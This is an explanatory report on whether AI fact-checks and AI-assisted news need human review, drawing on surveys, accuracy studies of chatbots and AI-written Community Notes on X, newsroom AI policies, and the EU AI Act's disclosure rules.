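
A responsible publisher takes reasonable care, and whether that requires a person to read every item depends on how often the system is wrong, how much harm a mistake does, and whether a correction can undo it. Suppose a tool that adds topic labels to articles gets one in fifty wrong. The publisher can fix the labels as people notice the mistakes. But if a tool that writes verdicts wrongly accuses one politician in fifty of a falsehood, a correction will not reach everyone who saw the accusation, so a responsible publisher would have someone read every verdict. The case for doing so would be much weaker if the error rate were one in a million. The argument from accountability will always hold, but whether it justifies checking every item depends on how accurate AI is at the time.

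One can avoid this dependence by saying that a verdict is a judgement and that somebody has to make it. If nobody at the organisation has thought about the claim, "we rate this false" is misleading even when the claim is false. A Dutch journalist interviewed for *On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) had a similar idea. He or she expected that some stories would soon say that a human had typed them, which readers should take to mean that the writer had checked the facts and talked to real people.

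I find this persuasive for verdicts that an organisation presents as its own considered view, but less so for translations, summaries and headlines. An organisation could also label a verdict as automated, and then it would not mislead anyone about who made it.

Fact-checkers make such distinctions themselves. Wolfe and Mitra sorted ways of working by whether a person or AI produces the material and whether a person or AI checks it. Their participants generally accepted AI checking AI when little was at stake or there was a clear measure of success. One used AI to improve the prompts for other AI systems. The organisations in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* would let community contributors handle simple, low-stakes claims, such as an old photograph presented as new, and keep contested or dangerous claims for professionals. They did not want AI to publish notes without human oversight, but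 the overseer did not always have to be a fact-checker.

Chatbots are harder to oversee because an editor cannot read an instant reply before it goes out. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants was testing a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to reply instantly to people on private messaging services such as WhatsApp. People can check the articles that such a chatbot draws on, but nobody checks the wording of each answer or whether it matches the question. If an organisation offers this service and calls human review non-negotiable, it must mean review of its published articles or the chatbot's sources, not of everything its readers receive.

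Participants also had mixed feelings about having AI write and a person check. Some feared that checking would take as much time as the AI saved, or that it would devalue the person's role. One said of finding information without ChatGPT that "it's just as quick for us to go and find it". Many were deeply uncomfortable with AI writing fact-checks at all. They saw human review as only a minimum condition and would have preferred a person to do the writing.

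### Does the rule protect jobs?

Fact-checkers have an obvious interest in a rule that a person must judge claims, because their jobs may depend on it. Meta has ended its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States and adopted a version of Community Notes instead, so the people interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* in 2025 were assessing a system that had taken work from their profession. The paper acknowledges that the change affects their authority and future relevance. In the earlier study by Wolfe and Mitra, one participant said that colleagues' fear of losing their jobs made it difficult to introduce AI.

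Dodds and colleagues studied professional authority, meaning the power and influence that journalists have because others recognise their expertise, ethical standards and role in deciding what becomes news. They interviewed 13 journalists, editors and managers at Dutch news organisations between May and August 2023. They found that newsrooms tried out AI tools, assessed what the tools could and could not do, and wrote guidelines that they kept revising. Dodds and colleagues call this process "controlled change" and argue that journalists maintain their authority by supervising AI in this way.

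One technology journalist objected to letting a model summarise 30 pages of documents, saying, "I get paid for thinking and critically reviewing documents." The journalist also said that AI systems make many mistakes, and that someone who relies on the summary skips the work of asking questions and looking for errors. This also hurts readers, because even an accurate summary may leave out the odd detail that would have made a reporter suspicious.

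An argument can be sound even when the person making it benefits from it. Surgeons benefit from the rule that only surgeons may operate, and it is still a good rule. Self-interest is a reason to look for other evidence, and some of it supports the fact-checkers. Their organisations were already checking the work of trained staff before ChatGPT existed, and Full Fact told Procter and colleagues that a complex piece could involve as many as eight or ten people.

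Journalists have also been happy to give up work that AI does well. One of the Dutch interviewees thought automatic transcription was more accurate than transcribing by hand. A data editor would not have minded if AI let the newsroom test alternative headlines on 30 articles instead of 15, but understood why others feared a takeover.

Dodds and colleagues go further and conclude that journalists see AI as a chance to redefine their role, not as an inherent threat to their authority. I give this less weight. It is based on interviews with 13 people, some of them managers, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and few people would tell an interviewer that they were protecting their status. Supervising a machine is also a good way to keep one's authority, so the finding is compatible with the sceptic's view.

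Transcription is a poor test because hardly anyone enjoys it. A better test will come if software becomes at least as good as fact-checkers at something they value, such as reaching a verdict. If they still insist on checking every item even though they rarely find errors, the sceptical explanation will look much stronger.

### What readers want, and what they believe

Two of Wolfe and Mitra's participants said their relationship with readers depends on offering information that experts have verified. Surveys of the public partly support this, though they cover news in general rather than fact-checks.

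For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the shares who said they were comfortable with each way of producing news:

| Who makes the news | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely AI | 12% |
| Mostly AI, with a human in the loop | 21% |
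| Mostly a human, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Entirely a human | 62% |

Adding a human check to AI-made news raised public comfort with it by nine percentage points. Putting a person in charge and letting AI help raised comfort by another 22 points. The public therefore prefers people to do most of the work, rather than just approve what AI has written.

The institute's newest survey, the *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), added Australia, Finland and Norway, with interviews from August to September 2026. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) reports that 12% were again comfortable with news made entirely by AI. Abu-Fadel's *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026), which an AI system drafted and Abu-Fadel edited, gives a figure of 19% for AI-made news with some human oversight. The difference from the earlier 21% is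 too small to mean much, especially with three new countries in the average.

People have not become more comfortable as they have used AI more. In the six original countries, the share using generative AI every week rose from 34% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. But ECO reports that 72% of the small group who get news from AI trust the answers. Using AI for news may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to use it for news. If use builds trust, public discomfort is another reason for human review that could fade.

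Public comfort with AI in news also depends on the subject. *What does the public in six countries think of generative AI in news?* reports the institute's spring 2024 survey, which asked about news produced mostly by AI with some human oversight. For sport, comfortable respondents outnumbered uncomfortable ones by five percentage points, while for politics the uncomfortable led by 33 points. Fact-checkers who cover politicians work in the area where the public is most wary of AI, even with a person checking it.

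Many readers also doubt that journalists check AI output. In 2025, only 33% thought that journalists always or often do so before publishing, about the same as the year before. The figure was 44% in Argentina and 25% in the United Kingdom. Among people who strongly trust the news, 57% believed that these checks happen, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrust it.

The Reuters Institute figures don't show whether believing that editors check AI output makes people trust the news, or whether people who trust the news assume that editors are careful. In either case, a check can reassure readers only if they know about it, though it can prevent errors even if they don't. Announcing it may do little to reassure the most distrustful readers, who would have to take the word of a newsroom they already think is unreliable.

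## How accurate is AI fact-checking when no professional checks it?

Accuracy depends mainly on the claim. AI does well when reliable written sources already settle the matter, and much worse with pictures and videos of very recent events. Most of the evidence comes from X, where AI checks claims in public in two ways, neither of which requires a professional fact-checker. Users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and get an answer that nobody has reviewed. AI also writes Community Notes, which appear only if enough users approve them.

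Developers replace their models every few months, so a result from 2025 may no longer describe the product of the same name.

### Chatbots that answer at once

X's users have been able to tag Grok in replies since March 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). Three months later Israel and Iran went to war, and many people asked Grok what was real. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, analysed about 130,000 posts for *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). About a third of the posts answered requests to check something (Euronews, 2025). DFRLab found that Grok struggled to confirm established facts, analyse fake pictures and avoid unsupported claims. Its answers were more consistent when it referred to Community Notes, but it still contradicted itself.

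People turned to Grok again when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes a platform full of fake war footage, posted by users whom X pays according to how many views their posts get. This time, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok sometimes missed manipulated material but at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.

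Full Fact has tested several chatbots more systematically. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about claims they were checking and put it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) just before publishing their own article. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards. Of those 33, 27 concerned pictures or video. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all mistook a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window for a real one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated.

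Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Fact-checkers also pick claims that are already misleading people, which are a harder test than a random sample.

OpenAI objected that the reporters had used a channel for developers, not the ChatGPT that most people use, and had supplied links to posts instead of the image files. Google made a similar complaint and added that the models were out of date. It said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. But Full Fact's articles were online by then, and the charity had found that chatbots often corrected themselves by citing its work, so Google's retest cannot show what a reader would have learned on the first day.

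AI models sometimes made errors even after a fact-check had been published. Two Gemini models continued to describe a fake picture of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

*@Grok Is This True?* is the best source for an actual rate. It covers nearly 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests that people sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, roughly ten percentage points more often than Grok agreed with them.

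The versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through the developer interface did better than the consumer version. Their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. OpenAI suggested that the reverse would be true of its own products, with the consumer version outperforming the developer version, so testing one version does not establish how accurate the other is.

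Some of the disagreement comes from the rating scale. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, tested how well 15 models could predict which of six ratings PolitiFact gave to each of more than 6,000 claims. A model that picks the rating next to PolitiFact's is wrong, even though it may have understood the claim. The models struggled, but giving them well-chosen evidence could help. This raises the question of whether chatbots usually fail to find the evidence or fail to use it.

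### Where the errors come in

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through an automated fact-checker to find where the system went wrong. The claims came from three standard datasets. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 contain claims about facts in Wikipedia, and people wrote those in FEVER 2.0 to trip up software. AVeriTeC contains real-world claims, with evidence from the web.

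The system first searches a collection of documents for passages about the claim. A controller may then trigger another search. The system gives at most eight passages to a language model, which classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it, conflicting or insufficient. Finally, fixed rules change the verdict to "not enough information" if the model's reply does not back it up.

In the first test, the researchers supplied only passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, so the search could hardly fail. The system retrieved all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but it still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. An especially common error was labeling a claim "not enough information" when it was clearly true or false. This happened with 34 claims, and the model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself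 reached no verdict. In the other 18 it did, but the rules changed the result to "not enough information".

One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The model found the sentence that refutes this and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected the mismatch but could only withdraw the verdict. Another rule, meant to check who said what, cancelled a correct verdict on the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it parsed "states" as a verb.

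In four cases, the evidence showed that a claim had started on a satirical or fake news site. The annotators counted this as a refutation, while the model's answer was that the passages contained nothing about the event itself. That answer is defensible, but it gives little help to a reader who wants to know whether to believe the story.

The second test used the full collections, with 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and tens of millions from archived web pages. Accuracy fell sharply.

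| Correct verdicts | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, evidence supplied | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| One search, full collection | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| AI agent that chooses its own searches, full collection | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

(Two-thirds of the AVeriTeC claims are false, so a system that always answered "refuted" would score 66%.)

Accuracy fell for different reasons on the two sets of claims. On the Wikipedia claims, the system did about as well as before when there was a definite answer. It did much worse on claims that the annotators had labelled "not enough information", getting 14 of 65 right compared with 49 in the first test. Once it had pages on the subject, it tended to give a definite verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether any evidence supported those verdicts, so some of the labels may be wrong. On the real-world claims,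 finding the evidence was a serious problem. The archive held every page the annotators had cited for only 39 of 99 claims, and the system gave the model all of the cited pages for just six.

More searching did not fix this. The agent made eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single search, but its gains and losses in the table are too small to distinguish from chance. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the single search scored 55.7%.

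The system also gave inconsistent verdicts. When the researchers repeated the single search on the full collections, the model received an identical request for 292 of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32.

These percentages describe a small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, and a leading model would probably score higher. But larger models have the same faults. The researchers gave identical evidence to ten models with up to 122 billion parameters, and all ten answered "not enough information" to some claims that had a definite answer. The smallest model did so least often. Eight of the ten sometimes gave verdicts that contradicted their own assessment of the evidence.

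### Political and language bias

Grok and Perplexity are more likely to rate posts by Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, according to *@Grok Is This True?*. This could be bias, or Republican accounts on X may have posted more inaccurate claims in 2025. Professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary people show the same pattern, which is evidence against a flaw specific to AI. However, the models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have the same biases as people.

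The choice of claims is also lopsided, with both Democrats and Republicans asking for checks on Republicans' posts more often. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. If this continues, each party may end up with its own fact-checker, and the two bots already disagree often. They gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and for 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

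In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses depended on their political party when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

There is less evidence on how language affects accuracy. Full Fact found that Grok and a Gemini model both mistook a Green Party candidate's Bengali campaign video for a victory celebration, but this is a single case. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that AI contributors to Community Notes write in languages and on topics that reflect how their operators set them up, which biases coverage. The figures for Grok and Perplexity come only from English requests, so they cannot show whether Bengali speakers get worse answers.

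### How AI writes Community Notes

X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes in September 2025. The best description of the process is *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and are therefore writing about their own product.

Users can request a note on a post or reply to it with a question such as "@grok is this true?". X gathers these posts into feeds for AI writers. Anyone can run an AI writer, but it has to qualify first. Among its latest 50 notes, at least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough must score well with a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful. Writers whose notes then do well may submit more, up to 500 a day.

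The busiest AI note writer on X is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer. A model first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research those posts and draft notes. Other models discard drafts that people would probably reject, that repeat recent mistakes, or that cite sources without the picture the note is supposed to explain. After the system submits a note, software checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if they are poor, sometimes after only three ratings. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings before X can show it to everyone.

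In four weeks of June 2026, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer selected 116,649 of them, drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes for 8,981. X ended up showing its notes on only 946. A chatbot has to answer everyone who asks, whereas this system can skip nearly all posts, and that alone should make its published notes better.

Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues reported that the Community Writer alone produced 52% in June.

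### Are AI notes better than human ones?

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, examined notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X had shown 18.0% of those written by AI and 8.9% of those written by people. These rates are hard to compare because AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything and use many of their notes to warn of cryptocurrency scams.

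Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison between AI and human notes by looking at notes on the same posts. They built an AI note writer that used Grok-4-fast to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to determine whether a note was justified and write it. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 on the same set of posts.

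X showed 18.02% of the notes written by people and 13.07% of those written by AI. However, the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore looked at the individual ratings, where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Among politically neutral raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes.

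AI notes had a modest advantage over human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71.0% of the time, the AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note was rated higher 13.2% of the time. The human writers were volunteers, so the result does not show that AI writes better fact-checks than professionals.

It also doesn't show that AI notes are more accurate. Raters who found fault with a note could tick a reason, and they ticked "incorrect" about equally often for AI notes (24.0%) and human ones (22.6%). They were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased, and raters who liked a note were more likely to praise its sources if AI had written it. Reuters was cited in 7.7% of AI notes and 1.6% of human ones. Human writers relied much more on other posts on X.

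Right-leaning raters favoured AI notes by only about 0.01, compared with nearly 0.10 among left-leaning raters. The gap might come from a slant in the notes or from distrust of the news organisations the notes cite. Li and Bakker had tried to prevent such a gap by instructing the system to look for sources from across the political spectrum.

Since February 2026, X has let Grok draft "collaborative notes", which it revises as contributors rate them and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions up to early May. The suggestions helped. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes that went through seven or more versions improved the most. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim brought some of the largest gains. Grok adopted nearly 38% of criticisms of its sources but only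 about 1% of suggestions that expressed a moral or personal judgement.

Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. This gap does not establish that human feedback makes notes worse, because half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, too few for most to have much chance of reaching that status. Most people who rated a first version did not return to rate the second. More than three-quarters of the posts these notes addressed had no other note, so the posts may also have been harder or less interesting. The suggestions came mainly from experienced contributors with strong political leanings, and nearly half contained nothing verifiable.

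### What users' ratings can and cannot replace

Raters do some of an editor's work by stopping notes that are badly sourced, slanted or pointless. A note that nobody rates never appears, so the ratings are a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. Raters may be better than an editor at judging whether both political sides will accept a note's wording, since few newsrooms could assemble such a varied panel. Some evidence also suggests that notes which pass are accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, and the subject has plenty of authoritative sources.

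Raters don't have to open a note's links, call an expert or look for evidence that the note left out, so people on both sides may well approve an AI note that cites a convincing but wrong source. R Street explains that X also holds back a note that most raters like if their support comes from only one political side, so a true statement can stay hidden because one party dislikes it. AI writers learn from these ratings, and SpaceXAI has trained one of its models on what people found helpful in the past. This rewards notes that people will approve, and approval matches accuracy closely on most subjects but not all.

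In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, one professional fact-checker called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Another thought that notes worked for small, uncontroversial matters but were "pretty bad when it's a contentious issue, a hard issue", partly because they appeared too late. Some fact-checkers use notes as tips about which claims are spreading. Participants also thought AI could help draft notes or merge several people's contributions into one.

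Nearly all of these fact-checkers were commenting before any AI note writers had started work, but their criticisms have held up fairly well. In R Street's data, X showed only 15.8% of AI notes on politics, though that was nearly three times the share for human notes. AI drafts notes in minutes, but human volunteers still rate them, and notes that received a verdict waited about six hours for it, whether AI or a person had written them.

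*Fact-checking at a crossroads* proposes that AI should sort claims into those volunteers can handle and those that need a professional. This division fits the evidence on what each group does well, but the sorting is the weak point. If AI classified a dangerous claim as simple, no professional would see it unless a volunteer noticed and passed it on.

### Which claims AI handles well

AI fact-checking works best where there are good written sources. In Li and Bakker's study, the AI's notes had their clearest advantage on health, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. AI is also good at recognising old falsehoods in a new form, because someone has usually already written the correction. Even when no professional checks the AI's output, it often relies on professionals' earlier work.

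AI fact-checking used to be clearly weak on pictures, and ordinary chatbots probably still are. Li and Bakker found little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and suggested adding reverse image search and a tool that reads SynthID, an invisible watermark that some companies put in AI images. Caulfield's November 2026 experiment with 82 photographs shows how much a purpose-built agent can now do. One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent found an interview implying that they first met around 2009, and identified the game's Xbox edition, which did not go on sale until June 2005, on a shelf in the background.

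Few human fact-checkers would have thought of that, and Caulfield concludes that manual fact-checking is over. The examples are good evidence that AI can do this work, but weaker evidence that it does so reliably, because Caulfield built the agent, alone judged its results and published no count of errors. The agent also could not read SynthID, so Caulfield added that check by hand for a few of the pictures, which took about thirty seconds.

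These results may differ from Full Fact's largely because of time and tools. The agent had all night and could trace a photograph back through earlier versions, while the chatbots had to answer one question about a link. People who tag a chatbot during a war want an answer within a minute, and by then there may be no earlier version to find or correction to cite.

AI is also unreliable at judging whether a claim needs correcting. People who criticized Li and Bakker's AI notes ticked "not needed" 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. R Street, however, reports that AI notes about satire and jokes were far more successful than human ones. Both findings can be true because R Street sorted notes by their wording. A note telling readers that a post is satire would count as a success in that category, but a note that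 corrects a joke as if it were serious might not mention satire and so might be left out.

People still find things that AI misses. In June 2026, 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI note, not even a rejected one. Miller and colleagues say that human writers often do best on fast-moving subjects and those that need "nuanced awareness".

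## Do newsroom codes and laws require human review?

Newsroom codes on AI commonly call for human supervision, but few specify who must check what. The law requires less. The European Union (EU) lets publishers omit an AI label if a person has reviewed the text, and New York's legislature dropped a review requirement from its news bill before passing it. Under either measure, a publisher could print AI text that nobody has read, as long as the text is labeled.

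### What the codes have in common

For *Guiding the Way* (2024), de-Lima-Santos, Yeung and Dodds analysed 37 sets of AI guidelines for the media from 17 countries and found human oversight among their shared principles. Canada's public broadcaster states: "No CBC journalism will be published or broadcast without direct human involvement and oversight." A CBC journalist must have vetted or vouched for everything that goes out. This allows for light review, since a journalist can vouch for a text after only skimming it. Hong Kong Free Press promises to "confirm and double-check" what AI produces because of the technology's limitations.

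It is harder to say how many of the 37 guidelines require a person to approve every item. The researchers used software to group the guidelines by vocabulary and named one of the three resulting topics "editors-in-the-loop". Its typical words were "journalism", "news", "fact", "newsroom", "idea" and "research". None of these refers to checking, so the name reflects the researchers' reading of the texts, and the topic can't be used to count the guidelines with that requirement. The sample also includes guidelines from a software company and a media regulator, and all but six of the 37 date from 2023.

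*Policies in Parallel?* (Becker, Simon and Crum, 2025) compared the AI policies of 52 news organisations and found that they were converging on transparency and human supervision of AI-generated content, although national and organisational differences still mattered.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because newsrooms copy each other. Of the 37 guidelines, 32 came from Europe or North America, and de-Lima-Santos and colleagues argue that organisations elsewhere tend to follow early adopters to seem legitimate. Dodds, interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *AI newsroom guidelines look very similar*, considers the similarity bad news. If thirty newsrooms borrowed their wording on human review from one that had thought hard about it, their codes would reflect only that newsroom's judgement.

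Fact-checkers' codes resemble those of other newsrooms. Fengler's *Fact-Checking* describes a project, presented at a German conference in 2026, that compared interviews with fact-checkers to the written guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations. Both the interviews and the guidelines stressed human oversight, accountability and openness about using AI. The guidelines often went further and prohibited the automated production of content, rather than only requiring a person to check it.

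The project found no fundamental discrepancy between the guidelines and practice. However, its evidence of practice was what fact-checkers told interviewers, and people who know their employer's rules are likely to describe their work in similar terms. Finding out whether they follow the rules when they are busy would require watching them work or examining records of their edits.

### Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian

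Three large news organisations apply the same principle in different ways. The table is based on *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026), which covers the organisations' public documents up to 2025 and the Guardian's revised policy of March 2026.

| | What a person must do | Who does it | Where AI is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Verify AI-generated claims before publication | Reuters journalists | Widely, including financial alerts |
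| BBC | Review and approve every AI-assisted story before publication | A journalist | Summaries, house style, translation |
| Guardian | Give explicit permission for the use, and oversee it | A senior editor gives permission | Limited tasks, such as image descriptions, transcription and analysis of parliamentary documents |

The BBC's rule is the clearest because it requires approval of every story before publication. Reuters' rule applies to claims, which suits a news agency that handles many figures. But Reuters can publish some financial alerts in six to eight seconds. That might be enough time for an editor to check one number against a press release, but hardly enough to judge whether it was the number that mattered. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi think Reuters can manage this risk partly because traders notice mistakes at once, but they warn that errors in political or investigative reporting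 may take months or years to surface.

The Guardian relies more on restricting what AI may do. Its earlier policy barred generative AI from making text or images for direct publication outside exceptional circumstances, and the new one still allows only limited uses. A senior editor's permission to use AI is a separate safeguard from a review of the output. If an editor lets a reporter use AI to transcribe an interview, someone still has to check the quotations against the recording.

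Newsrooms can also change or ignore their own rules. During a strike in December 2024, the Guardian's management allegedly used ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and write image descriptions. Management disputes the details. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, says newsrooms' guidelines are "not enforceable" (Ethics and Journalism Initiative, *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, 2026).

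Unions can enforce their contracts, so Politico's journalists were able to take its unedited AI summaries to an arbitrator. According to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, union negotiations have produced the strongest controls on AI in newsrooms over the past two years. These contracts help only where there is a union to enforce them, and the Politico ruling came long after readers had seen the summaries.

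### From principle to instructions

*Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), by the research organisation Center for News, Technology & Innovation, reviews 30 research articles on the subject. Three of the articles directly examined newsroom policies, 97 in total. These policies prioritised human supervision of AI tools and human verification of their output, but few set out concrete steps or a clear way to ensure compliance. Some allowed "appropriate" uses of AI without defining the word.

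A rule such as "a journalist must check AI output before publication" doesn't specify whether the journalist must open the sources or may rely on general knowledge, or whether the person who wrote the prompt may also approve the result. Two newsrooms could both comply even if one gathered the evidence for each claim again and the other only looked for typos.

A vague rule still has some value because it bars staff from publishing AI text unread and gives editors grounds to object when someone does. Detailed instructions also go out of date quickly when tools change every few months. CNTI cautions that research lags behind policy, so some newsrooms may have added practical detail since the studies appeared.

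The codes are particularly weak on bias. They concentrate on what AI produces and rarely give practical guidance on tools bought from other companies. For example, a translation tool may assume that doctors are men and nurses are women. A better code would address this bias when the newsroom chooses the tool. That may not be enough, since one study CNTI reviewed found that most of the contracts it examined let developers change their terms without notice.

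In a late-2024 survey of 221 journalists in the Global South, about 80% said their newsroom had no AI policy. Claudia Báez, a member of CNTI's working group, says that in Latin America even organisations with policies rarely make them part of daily work. She says journalists use personal AI accounts without oversight, and the human in the loop exists "as a concept rather than as a practical safety measure". She cites El Espectador in Colombia, where AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months. The Mexican outlet La Silla Rota has tried to make its policy part of daily work by giving staff a chatbot that answers questions about when they may use AI.

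Newsroom work can also change while the code stays the same. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, reviewed about 200 works and concluded that editorial judgement passes to language models through everyday use, without anyone explicitly deciding to hand it over. They divide editorial authority into the right to decide what to publish, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the result. An editor who signs off on stories that AI selected and framed is still responsible for them but has given up much of the decision-making. This change would go unnoticed under most codes, because a person still approves each story.

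### Three approaches to governing AI

Ramaa Sharma's interviews for the Reuters Institute with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries help explain why some newsrooms have so little in place to support their rules. Sharma found three broad approaches.

In some newsrooms, journalists use tools such as ChatGPT without a formal policy or oversight, often because nobody has the time or money to set these up. Other newsrooms begin with written principles, set up a committee from several departments, and have people check AI-generated content. A few larger organisations have created specialist posts or teams. Czech Television appointed its first Responsible AI and Strategy Officer, the lawyer Veronika Macurova Krizova, in January 2026. At the BBC, James Fletcher's team handles risk, policy and testing, while a separate editorial unit remains in charge of editorial principles.

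A newsroom with little money can still set rules for AI. *Platformisation, Power, and AI Governance in the Newsroom* (Elsheikh and Jackson, 2026) examines the Egyptian news organisation Al-Masry Al-Youm, which depends on technology from global companies. Its staff taught themselves to use AI and drew up ethical limits. Elsheikh and Jackson call this "defensive AI governance" because the newsroom used limits and supervision to protect its credibility and editorial authority, rather than aiming for full automation. This is a single case, but it suggests that dependence on outside technology can make a newsroom more cautious.

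Almost every newsroom Sharma spoke to still regarded human oversight as the main safeguard for AI-generated content, but several interviewees worried about the people who have to provide it. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, had to ask middle managers who were already "super packed" to take on AI governance. Scroll, an Indian news site, limited how much AI-assisted work its staff had to review because checking it line by line was exhausting them.

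Some newsrooms are building controls into their software that operate every time, because editors may forget a written rule or lack the time to follow it. Sannuta Raghu, who leads AI product work at Scroll, has been implementing the "News Atom", which labels each sentence with where it came from, who said it and its context. If AI later reuses the sentence in a summary, an editor could trace it to its source, though the label cannot show whether the source was right.

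Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation that serves Spanish speakers in the United States, limits its chatbot for migrants to selected official sources and its own journalism. It also negotiated regular automated tests with the company that built the chatbot, and its staff run their own evaluation every two weeks.

Sharma gives only a few examples of the move from written rules to built-in controls, so it may not be widespread. Fletcher wants the BBC's approach to AI to depend on culture as much as compliance. Thousands of BBC staff already make risky editorial decisions each day, mostly without help, and can consult a central team. That model has worked for human journalism, where the person deciding usually knows how the story came about, but someone who receives a finished draft from AI knows much less about how it was produced.

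### What European law exempts

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has both undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and been published under the editorial responsibility of a person or organisation.

The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems but left this duty in place, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The regulation also gave developers of existing AI systems more time to add machine-readable marks to their output. That extension does not cover the Act's other transparency duties, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. The European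 Commission's page on its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the extension more loosely, but even on that reading it ended on 2 December 2026.

In guidelines issued on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly enough to include politics, public health, consumer safety and the environment, so most fact-checks would qualify. In one of its examples, a newspaper whose website carries an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision must label the summary unless it meets the conditions for the exemption. The rule does not cover a news summary that a chatbot gives to one user, because nobody has published it, but separate transparency duties apply to people's direct contact with AI systems.

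The guidelines are more demanding than most newsroom codes. They define human review as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check that the facts are accurate. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on grounds of substance, and exercises it.

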